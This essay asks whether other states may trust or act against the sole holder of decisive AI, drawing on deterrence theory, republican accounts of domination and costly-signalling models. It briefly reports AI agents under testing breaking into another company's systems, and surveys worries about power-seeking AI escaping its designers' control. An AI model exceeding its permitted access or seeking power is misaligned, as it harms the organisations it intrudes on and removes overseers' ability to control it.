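# Should the sole holder of a decisive technology be trusted, and what may everyone else do about it?

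## Sole possession of a decisive technology

If one country became the only one to control a technology that could overpower all the rest, the others would have to decide whether to trust it and, if not, what to do about it. Most current writing on the problem is about the United States and artificial intelligence (AI). Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, start from the possibility that the United States acquires AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else does. The United States already has several advantages in AI development, and a small early lead might compound into a large one. It might then design weapons that no other country can match, cripple foreign computer networks or meddle expertly in foreign politics. The American government might have no wish to do any of this to China or Russia, and might publicly promise not to. China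 and Russia would still have to judge whether the promise would hold, while nobody knew quite how much the new systems could do.

In this example the United States is the *lone holder*, the only party that controls a decisive technology. A company or a smaller group could also be a lone holder. China and Russia are *non-holders*, parties that lack the technology and are exposed to the holder's power. Canada and Brazil are also non-holders, because the term covers allies and bystanders as well as rivals.

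### How much advantage is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his definition, which requires technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a definition from forthcoming work by Coates, which requires the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Both definitions set a very high bar, but Bostrom's does not specify how long the domination must last, while Coates's requires permanence. Under a strict reading of Coates's definition, a temporary decisive advantage is a contradiction in terms, but Patell and Guest still discuss one because rivals may well expect to catch up. It is simplest to keep the permanence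 requirement and define a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for its owner to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Anything shorter is a temporary lead.

Superior strength alone is not enough for this. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted there. The essay's standard includes keeping moral harm to an acceptable level, so a holder with fewer scruples would need a smaller margin of strength. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* distinguishes dominating the world from being able to destroy it. A dominant power may need to be safe from every present or future attack, which destructive power alone does not ensure.

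The first country to build the technology may hold it alone for only a few months if rivals are close behind or steal it. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to win the race, but thought American laboratories were so poorly secured that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished system. Karl Mueller considers whether China might even prefer to come second in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a volume from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He suggests that Beijing could let the Americans develop the technology first, acquire the results through espionage and count on making better use of them.

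Sole possession may also be temporary, as it was for the United States with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. It becomes lasting if the holder uses that time to stop others from catching up, or if the technology itself keeps widening the gap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that, past a certain point in AI development, the leader could hold its advantage indefinitely or even increase it.

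*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts the possible advantages by their effect on nuclear deterrence. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue adversaries and project power widely while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could also escape nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, though the difference matters little to a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

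### What non-holders will do, should do and may do

Non-holders who fear a monopoly may act before it exists. *Preventive action* aims to stop a threat that may arise later, when no attack is imminent, as when a state sabotages a data centre because the system in training there might yield a superweapon in two years. *Preemptive action* responds to an attack that the actor believes is imminent, as when a state bombs missiles that the enemy is fuelling for launch. Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for both. Mateusz, for example, uses it for a Chinese strike to stop the United States from completing a decisive system. The two need separate names because the case for force is usually weaker the further off the threat is.

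Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as preventive attacks, along with missile strikes, but not the ordinary tools of peaceful competition. He also notes that the holder might launch such an attack itself to keep others from catching up.

One can ask whether non-holders will take any such action, whether it would be prudent, and whether they are entitled to take it. History and research on how states bargain can help predict whether China would attack American data centres. Whether an attack would be prudent depends on China's own interests. An attack that delayed the American programme by a few months and led to nuclear war would be foolish, however tempting Chinese leaders found it. Whether China is entitled to attack depends on what it owes to other people, including those who work in the data centres and those whom a wider war would kill. A frightened government may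 well do something both reckless and wrong, and restraint may be wise even when a government's complaint is just.

The literature does not always separate predictions about what rivals will do from claims about what they are permitted to do. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act, which is a forecast and does not justify acting. Their proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it, both describes the current situation between states and recommends a policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more careful when they discuss whether to race for advanced AI. They ask whether racing serves a country's interests, and treat the view that it is morally right as a further claim that needs its own premises.

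### Whether AI could confer such an advantage

Nobody has yet built the kind of system in dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) still calls superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) a theoretical possibility, though it reports that coding agents already play a crucial part in building new AI systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR reported in August.

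Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case that superintelligence would be decisive. He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers, working day and night, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army, Iraq's, in a 100-hour ground war with roughly equal numbers. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage. If AI systems rapidly improved their own successors, a lead of months might be enough.

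The Gulf War, however, is an example of subnuclear dominance, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. To extend the argument to a strategic monopoly, Aschenbrenner relies on conjectures about future hardware. Better sensors would find mobile launchers and the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar possibilities more cautiously. They add that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so a list of particular weapons understates what its sole owner might gain.

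James Fearon, a political scientist, gives the fullest reply in his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume. He notes that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares earlier wars to wrestling matches and a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater nuclear risk can hold out against a stronger opponent. A government fighting for its survival will accept a high risk. Economic growth and better drones do not change this. To do so, AI would have to make possible either a strike that destroys the other side's arsenal before anyone can fire it, or a nearly perfect defence.

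The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed. If, for illustration, the strike needed a thousand independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. Backups would improve those odds, and Aschenbrenner's drones are in effect backups for one another, but they would not help an attacker who was wrong about where a submarine was. The target could deploy more decoys. China could even station missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, and Russia in Lake Baikal, where no anti-submarine force could reach them. A cyberattack on the command system might paralyse an arsenal for a time, but the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons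 physically or topple the government. The target can also reduce the risk of a cyberattack by disconnecting its critical systems from outside networks.

Fearon thinks defence looks no easier. Missiles can change course at random, decoys can overwhelm the sensors, and a state that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

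Partial success does not help the attacker much either. According to Rodriguez's summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, even a first strike that AI made 95 per cent effective would leave the stakes unchanged. If that means destroying 95 of every 100 warheads, a rival with 400 would keep 20. Patell and Guest accept that a decisive advantage requires the holder to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and that a set of demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Coates, whose definition they use, thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to be enough.

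Fearon's argument requires the threatened state to adapt in time, and his opponents reasonably doubt that it could. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated research, a rival could find weaknesses faster than such a programme could correct them. AI may also change the relative cost of missiles and defences. At present, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, each dollar that one side spends on missiles forces the other to spend ten on defence. If automation cut the price of an interceptor to 100,000 dollars while the rival's missiles still cost a million, building more interceptors would make sense.

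Neither reply deals with the smuggled warhead, and the holder would also have to manufacture its sensors, drones and interceptors. The outcome therefore depends largely on how quickly automated industry could produce and deploy them, compared with how quickly a state without such industry could hide, disperse and disconnect what it already has. Argument may not be able to settle some of the remaining dispute. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, and he doubts that policy discussion can get anywhere if people may assume that AI can do anything physics allows. Rendall and colleagues reply, in effect, that people speculating about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is equally a reason to doubt the limits Fearon places on AI and Aschenbrenner's confidence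 that the holder would win easily.

A strategic monopoly looks unlikely on present evidence, though a very fast advance would make it hard to rule out. Dominance below the nuclear level is more plausible. Fearon grants that AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear opponent does not consider vital, and his example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects even these gains to be smaller than enthusiasts suppose. In Ukraine, each side has used jamming equipment and simple netting against the other's drones, and an army that relied on AI would still need a constant supply of replacement machines.

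### Why beliefs matter as much as capabilities

Those without the technology have to act on what they believe the holder will soon be able to do. Mueller holds that the risk of attack depends less on the true rate of progress than on what decision-makers think it is. Weisiger, who is sceptical about military AI, reaches a similar view, that it will destabilise politics only if leaders accept inflated claims about it. So even if Fearon is right about submarines and decoys, a government he has not persuaded may still attack.

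Accurate beliefs will be hard to form. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that attempts to measure them are imprecise and often inaccurate. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American aircraft collected the radioactive traces on paper filters. Some senior American officials still doubted the result, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, which calls an equivalent of those filters unlikely for AI. Leaders could err in either direction. Those with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which Rendall and colleagues count among the reasons to doubt that preventive war will come. But they might also panic once they saw a rival's systems improving rapidly.

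Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may be unsure whether a decisive advantage from AI is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. A government that gave each a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, would put the chance of such a threat at one in eight. American reassurances mainly address the last doubt, whereas news of a technical breakthrough could shift the other two overnight.

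## Why others may object even to a well-meaning holder

Suppose the American promise is sincere. Other governments can still object, and they do not need to catch the holder in a lie to do it. Their objection has four premises:

1. The holder could subjugate or destroy the others.
2. They could neither check its power nor recover after it had misused that power.
3. They lack sufficient evidence that its good intentions are real and will last.
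4. Nobody is obliged to accept such exposure on another's word.

If all four premises are true, non-holders have a legitimate complaint before any abuse occurs. Their complaint is about their position, so the holder cannot answer it by pointing out that it has done nothing to them yet. The strength of the complaint also varies by country. Russia could probably still retaliate against a holder that had only subnuclear dominance, so the first premise is doubtful in its case. Brazil has no nuclear arsenal, so the premise becomes true of Brazil much sooner.

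### Trust and reliance

Governments often speak of trust when they mean something weaker. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. We can rely on people's habits, fears or greed even if they wish us ill, but when we trust them, we rely on their good will towards us. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Shoppers who no longer trust strangers not to poison the food on the shelves may still rely on a poisoner's fear of the security guard. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will.

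Baier means her account to cover firms and nations as well as individuals. In her fuller version, one party trusts another with something it values and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. This discretion is useful because nobody can write instructions for every case, but it is also dangerous because the trusted party can pass off deliberate abuse as an honest mistake. A country that trusted a lone holder would give it almost total discretion over national survival and self-government.

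Rivals mostly rely on each other without trust. Moscow does not need to believe in American good will as long as it can count on American fear of retaliation, but the United States would lose that fear if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The political scientist Russell Hardin gave an account of trust that depends less on good will. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he held that I trust you when I think you have an interest in taking my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. My interests are then "encapsulated" in yours. A lone holder might meet this standard with countries whose trade or cooperation it still valued. But if its machines could supply most of what it used to buy from abroad, it would have less reason to care whether those relationships lasted. Non-holders would then depend mainly on its good will, the motive outsiders find hardest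 to observe.

A holder can offer others evidence that it is trustworthy, and can fairly complain if they refuse to look at it, but it cannot demand their trust. Baier thinks that most adults cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. If we already trust the speaker, the words may reassure us. Otherwise, we properly ask what grounds we have for trusting them.

The word "trust" can also suggest that someone has given the holder its power. When President Truman called the American atomic bomb a "sacred trust" in October 1945, no other country had entrusted it to him. The same would be true of a lone holder of advanced AI. Non-holders would be vulnerable whether they liked it or not, and could decide only whether to accept their vulnerability. A government's refusal to accept it is not in itself a hostile act.

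### The kindly master

So far the objection depends on doubts about the holder's intentions. A tradition in political philosophy that goes back to the Roman Republic suggests that something would be wrong even without those doubts. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, told the magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, having a master made a person unfree, and that they illustrated this with the slave of a kindly and gentle master. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he explains that the slave had no legally secured independence, however much latitude the master gave. If we equate freedom with the absence of interference, it is hard to say what this slave lacks, because nobody is interfering.

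Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. Nathan Wood's *Republican International Relations* applies Pettit's 1997 definition to relations between states. Under that definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the person subject to it has no control over it, whether or not it is capricious. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) illustrates the idea with a bridled horse that wanders where it pleases only because its rider has not yet pulled on the reins.

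Pettit's definition of domination requires less than some others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists tend to agree that domination is a kind of unconstrained and unjust power. If injustice is part of the definition, non-holders who call the holder's position domination are assuming what they need to prove. They do better to use the word for unchecked power and argue separately that such power wrongs them.

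If the United States were the lone holder, even a friendly one, Canada would be in the slave's position. It could pass its own laws, choose its trading partners and vote as it liked at the United Nations only as long as Washington allowed it, even if Washington never interfered. Canadian ministers would soon learn which policies annoyed the Americans and might quietly drop them without being ordered to. American elections and courts would not solve this, because they give Americans some control over their government but don't extend that control to Canadians.

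States are not persons, and some dominate their own citizens, so it is not obvious why anyone should care if a foreign power dominates the Chinese government. The best answer is that the Chinese people themselves have grounds to object. Foreign domination would not free them from their present rulers, and it would subject them to a second power that could veto any government they later chose. A ruling party that objects only because it might lose its unchecked power at home has a much weaker case.

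Philosophers disagree about whether this objection is really about freedom. As Pettit acknowledges, Niko Kolodny has challenged the role that republicans give to non-domination. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny traces many such complaints to a claim against standing below another person in a hierarchy. Non-holders don't need to settle that dispute, because Canada would be both unfree in Pettit's sense and plainly subordinate.

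### Would the holder accept the same position?

One way to test the objection is to reverse the roles. Suppose China alone has the technology and sincerely promises never to threaten the United States, and Americans have only as much evidence about China as the Chinese would have about the United States if it were the holder. Would the US government accept that arrangement?

The United States almost certainly would not be content to come second to China in the race for superintelligence and rely on Chinese assurances. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. In *AI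 Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that Russia likewise would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

An American government that would refuse to rely on a sincere promise from China cannot consistently hold that its own sincere promise is enough. It has to point to a relevant difference between itself and China that the Chinese have reason to recognise. The obvious candidates are competitive elections, independent courts and a free press. These may well make an American holder less dangerous than a Chinese one, including to foreigners, since voters dislike wars and journalists expose secret plans. But Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. If a president no longer needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials or taxpayers, elections, courts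 and the press might no longer restrain the holder.

The reversal does not prove that the holder is untrustworthy. Washington might be wrong to refuse, and both governments might be more frightened than the facts warrant. One of them might also be the safer holder, and trusting only that one would then be as consistent as letting a surgeon, but not a stranger, operate on you.

Non-holders can fail the test too. If Beijing would happily keep a monopoly of its own, it objects only to someone else having one. Its indignation is then hard to take seriously, although its complaint may still be sound. Brazil is unlikely ever to be the sole holder, so it can make the same complaint without seeming hypocritical.

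### A good record

The third premise is weakest where the holder has behaved well for a long time. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to conquer anyone. It has been far stronger than Canada for much longer than that monopoly lasted, and has not invaded since the War of 1812. Baier's standard for reasonable trust is also fairly modest. She asks for good grounds for confidence in the other's good will "or at least" the absence of good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. On the weaker condition, a close ally could reasonably trust an American holder without special proof, but Russia and China, adversaries of the United States for decades, could not. The third premise is therefore true of some non-holders and doubtful for others, and a country can move between the groups. For example, President Trump's talk in 2025 of making Canada the fifty-first state gave Canadians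 reason to trust the United States less.

Even a good record is only limited evidence of how a lone holder will behave, because the holder built that record before it had sole control of the technology. A cashier who has never stolen while auditors were watching has given less evidence of honesty than one who has never stolen while alone with the money. American restraint towards other countries has always been partly due to the expected losses from war and the likely reaction of other powers, so very little of the country's history shows how it would behave without these pressures.

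Baier holds that people who trust others are especially vulnerable to harm they have not yet noticed, or to disguised ill will. An invasion would be hard to overlook, but a holder that used its systems to tilt foreign elections or weaken foreign laboratories might keep a clean public record for years.

Others also cannot tell from a government's record what its AI systems will do, so an ally that fully trusts the American president might still have no reason to trust the systems. Rendall and colleagues review the worry that advanced AI may pursue goals its designers did not intend. They report that in a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that if a state let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, even its allies would justifiably be gravely concerned, since they too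 would suffer if the state lost control.

### Large benefits

A holder may also object to the fourth premise by saying that the others would be much better off. Rendall and colleagues, who are critical of an AI race, accept that rapid growth could ease international tensions, that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, and that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements. If the holder gave Brazil new medicines and cheap energy, it might seem ungrateful of Brazil to complain.

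In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way however good her intentions, because nobody asked her to take charge of the nursery. Similarly, a holder that improved Brazil's health care would not gain a right to decide Brazil's future. The benefits would give Brazil a reason to accept the arrangement. If it accepted with full knowledge of the terms, and could have refused without suffering for it, it would lose most of its grounds for complaint. In practice the second condition would be hard to meet, since the holder could overpower Brazil.

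In most cases the holder could also share the benefits without keeping unchecked power, for example by exporting a vaccine while letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. The objection is stronger where only sole control could deliver the benefit, as it might if several competing developers were each likely to build something that killed everyone. Being subject to one careful holder's power might well be the lesser evil then, and non-holders would be unreasonable to insist on competition. They would still have a claim to any safeguards compatible with avoiding the disaster.

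### Luck and the friendly superintelligence

Luck puts the most radical challenge to the fourth premise by asking whether we should want to be free of all domination. He is replying to the argument that we should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist, because it would dominate us by being able to interfere with us as it liked. Luck points out that the same argument applies to God. God would dominate us even if God were good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and even if God consulted us before acting, because we could not remove God from power if we disliked the result. We also could not look God in the eye as an equal, which is Pettit's everyday test of whether one person dominates another. Anyone persuaded by the argument about AI should therefore hope that God does not exist, and Luck expects that conclusion to surprise many admirers of Pettit.

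Luck responds by denying that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which new technologies slowly corrupt humanity, until it resolves to attack any alien civilisation that has superintelligence or is close to getting it. In one version, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all sentient life everywhere. In the other, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck finds the second future better, even though the AI in it dominates us. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

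Luck supports this with the example of parents. Anca Gheaus argues that parents cannot give children adequate and intimate care without some unchecked power over them, and that parents should keep that power to the minimum. Luck also accepts that preventing a wrong does not always justify interference. An outsider should not step in when a parent scolds a child a little too harshly, but should stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

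Luck concedes that a friendly superintelligence would reduce our freedom and denies only that the loss must be bad on balance. But he stipulates a dominator that never interferes for the wrong reasons. No state can guarantee that, and Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would meet this standard. If non-holders cannot tell whether they face such a dominator, the third premise stands and his argument gives them no reason to worry less. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, reply that his approach is highly problematic if we understand how a superintelligence works and even more so if we do not. Most foreign governments would not understand how it works, because the holder would have strong reasons to keep both the system and its instructions secret.

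The comparison with God also leaves out the holder's choices. A government decides to build a decisive technology, to keep it from others and to refuse inspection, whereas on the usual view nobody built God and nobody decides from year to year whether to share divine power. Non-holders can therefore complain to someone who could have acted differently.

The comparison with parents also gives others a reason to object to a permanent holder. Baier points out that parents, unlike God, are vulnerable to their children, hardly at all at first but a good deal later, and that a grown child may deal with an ageing parent more or less as an equal. A state a few years behind the holder might see itself as the child and accept its position for a while. But if the holder had a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, the other state would never become its equal.

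Luck's argument still supports the more limited conclusion that not every exercise of unchecked power is wrong. If a lone holder used its power only to stop atrocities, the intended victims would have good reason to welcome it, and the perpetrators could hardly complain that it had violated their freedom. But the victims might reasonably prefer a rescuer they could restrain.

### Unequal power is everywhere

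A more practical opponent will say that the objection covers too many cases. The United States could destroy Brazil with its nuclear weapons, yet Brazilians are not much worried by this. A dozen neighbours could band together against one household, and a man with a gun could shoot almost anyone he passed in the street. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then everybody dominates everybody else, and the complaint is not specific to a lone holder.

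The second premise is the best answer to this. The gunman has to reckon with the police, and the neighbours would have to agree on a plan and then face the courts. States face weaker checks, but an American government that threatened Brazil with nuclear attack would still alarm its allies, provoke other nuclear powers and gain a ruined country of no use to it. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that many traditional military inequalities were damaging but bearable, whereas a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely. This is a difference of degree, but a very large one if the technology does what they expect.

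The world does not fully accept existing inequalities of power. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, although none of the nuclear powers took part. Many governments put up with other states' arsenals because they cannot remove them, not because they consent to them. Anyone persuaded by the complaint against an AI monopoly should probably give the older complaint about nuclear arsenals more weight than great powers usually do.

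It is harder to say what would satisfy the objectors. One possible remedy is to give rivals the technology too, so that each can deter the other. But Callum MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, asks whether domination depends on inequality at all. Domination is usually first defined as an arbitrary power to interfere, which does not mention inequality. On that definition, two states that could annihilate each other might each dominate the other, and equal armaments would make their relationship safer without making either of them free. A second holder would do even less for Brazil, which would have two potential masters. Wood thinks "reciprocal power", in which states check each other by their own strength, is untenable, and concludes that we must work towards a global state. But a global state with sole control of the technology would itself be a lone holder, and would need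 to answer to its members far more reliably than any international body does today. Few critics of an AI monopoly want to go that far, but they can make the smaller demand that the holder accept as much outside control as is practicable.

### What the complaint entitles non-holders to do

If a man builds a large dam above his neighbour's house and refuses to let anyone inspect it, she has good reason to object even before it leaks. She may demand an inspection, refuse to sell him cement and ask the other villagers to help her. Her objection does not by itself justify blowing up the dam, especially if there are workmen on it and other houses below.

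Hendrycks and Khoja are more permissive about threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. Researchers at RAND had called such a threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, whereas a threat of sabotage is an attempt to preserve some balance of power. They think it can be a proportionate and justifiable response to a bid for complete power. Their argument is reasonable when a state openly seeks dominance but less convincing when the holder has no such aim, although rivals may be unable to tell which kind of holder they face.

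Others can complain simply because the holder has not shown itself to be safe, but to justify an attack they ordinarily need positive reason to think it is dangerous. The government that put the chance of a threat to its survival at one in eight has every right to object to living with that risk. But if it attacked on that estimate, there would be a seven-in-eight chance that the country it attacked would never have threatened its survival. A great enough danger might justify an attack even then, but that would take a separate argument about how bad the danger was, what else the government could have tried and whom the attack would harm.

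Third parties can also apply the four premises to the attacker. If China bombed American data centres and risked a nuclear war, it would expose Brazil to a danger that Brazil could not check and might not recover from, and Brazil would have only Beijing's word that the attack was necessary.

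## How a holder could make its restraint believable

Non-holders complain partly because they lack evidence that the holder's good intentions are real and will last. A well-meaning holder has an obvious reason to supply that evidence, and also a selfish one, since a frightened rival may attack before the technology is ready. Patell and Guest base their case for American restraint on the selfish reason. They argue that a war with a near-equal power would probably do the United States great harm even if it won, and that the ability to crush such a power may not be worth that harm. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at times arranged its nuclear forces for stability with the Soviet Union rather than for winning a nuclear war.

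Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building such trust. Their proposal is narrow, though, because a restrained holder promises only not to threaten the survival of other states. It could keep that promise and still, for example, dictate Canada's trade policy. Restraint can make non-holders less afraid, but most forms leave them under the holder's power.

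### Why promises are weak evidence

A hostile government would promise restraint as readily as a peaceful one, so a rival learns very little from the promise alone. A signal is informative only if a hostile government would be less willing to send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of signal. Leaders can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, or sink costs, by spending money up front, as when they mobilise troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

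Assurances are harder to make credible than threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a rising state's growth makes its threats more believable, because it will be more willing to fight later, but makes its promises to behave less believable, because others will be less able to punish it for breaking them. A hostile state's best course is often to cooperate until it is strong. In the early 2000s, China was doing little to overturn the existing order, but American observers struggled to tell whether it was hostile, because a hostile China would have behaved the same way to avoid American opposition while it grew. The uncertainty led Washington to hedge against China, though not to attack it. If the United States became the lone holder, Beijing would have the same difficulty judging American intentions, with much more at stake.

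Patell and Guest divide the difficulty into two problems. The *power shift problem* is that penalties that would restrain the United States today may be trivial once it is dominant. Losing a hundred billion dollars would hurt the present government, but perhaps not one whose economy AI had multiplied many times over. The *type shift problem* is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing leaders change their minds. In signalling theory, a state's "type" is the set of characteristics that others cannot observe. Here, it is the state's appetite for exploiting a decisive strategic advantage. The standard models assume that a state's type never changes, but adversaries who believe that power corrupts will expect American intentions to get worse as dominance comes within reach.

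### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two kinds of signal, sunk costs and tying hands. The four differ in when the signaller incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects the cost. Sunk costs are immediate, and later conduct cannot change them. Installment costs are also fixed but come later, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. A state that ties its hands incurs a cost later, and only if it breaks its word. Reducible costs are immediate, but the state can recover them by doing what it said it would do.

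Patell and Guest test all four in a simple model. The future holder is either restrained or aggressive, and only the holder knows which. It chooses a signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival holds back, the holder acquires a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose both types of holder gain 10 by avoiding the war, and an aggressive holder gains another 100 by exploiting its advantage, while a restrained one gains nothing more by doing so.

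| Kind of cost | When the holder pays | Does good conduct spare it the cost? | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | None, since an aggressive holder will pay whatever a restrained one will |
| Installment | Later | No | None, for the same reason |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Stops abuse if the penalty is above 100 |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, through a refund | Stops abuse if the deposit is above 100 |

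Suppose first that the holder spends money on a gesture of goodwill and can never get it back. A restrained holder would spend up to 10, because that is all peace is worth to it. An aggressive holder would spend up to 110, because peace also gives it the chance to collect the 100. Either type would pay 5 or 10, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the holder do so. Only an aggressive holder would pay more than 10, so a rival who knew these figures should treat a payment of 50 as a warning. Sunk costs can make a threat believable because a state that means to fight usually cares more about the prize than a bluffer does and will pay more to keep it. They do not make an assurance believable here, because a holder that is lying about its restraint gains more from peace than an honest one does.

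Spreading the sacrifices over time does not help, since an aggressive holder would keep making them until it was ready to strike. A dominant holder could also stop making them whenever it liked, and Quek notes that a signaller who can stop may need some further penalty to make the sacrifices themselves believable.

A holder could instead agree to a forfeit that it loses only if it abuses its power. Suppose an aggressive holder would gain 100 by exploiting its lead. If the forfeit were 60, it would agree, wait, exploit its lead and finish 40 ahead. If the forfeit were above 100, exploiting its lead would leave it worse off than keeping its word. A restrained holder would agree as well, since it never expects to lose the forfeit. With a forfeit that large, non-holders still could not tell which type they faced, but they could rely on the forfeit without trusting the holder, because both types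 would behave the same way.

Patell and Guest find one special case in which a forfeit would also expose an aggressive holder. If the holder feared its rivals catching up so much that it would rather fight at once than leave its lead unused, it would reveal itself by refusing a forfeit of more than 110.

They model the type shift problem just as simply. If the rival would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from subjugation, it should hold back only while the chance that a restrained holder will turn aggressive is at most one in ten. If it would lose 1,000 from subjugation, the limit falls to one in a hundred. This calculation assumes that a holder that turns aggressive will exploit its lead, but it need not do so if a sufficient forfeit is already in place. If dominance is worth 100 to the holder, a penalty above 100 would restrain a newly aggressive government as well as an old one. New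 leaders would undo the arrangement only if they valued dominance more than anyone had allowed for, say at 300 instead of 100, or if they found a way to escape the penalty. A prudent rival would therefore ask for a forfeit well above its best estimate of what dominance is worth to the holder.

### Public promises and refundable deposits

The familiar way for a government to commit itself is to make a public promise. If it breaks the promise, voters or foreign governments may punish it, and political scientists call this penalty an *audience cost*. Voters may not enforce a promise to an adversary, because they have little reason to punish a president for breaking it if the United States gains. The experimental evidence is mixed. Yoder reports experiments in which audience costs were weaker for broken assurances than for broken threats, or did not appear at all, while Patell and Guest cite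 one survey experiment that found such costs can make assurances credible. Even that result comes from ordinary politics, so it may not apply to a leader who has just won control of the world.

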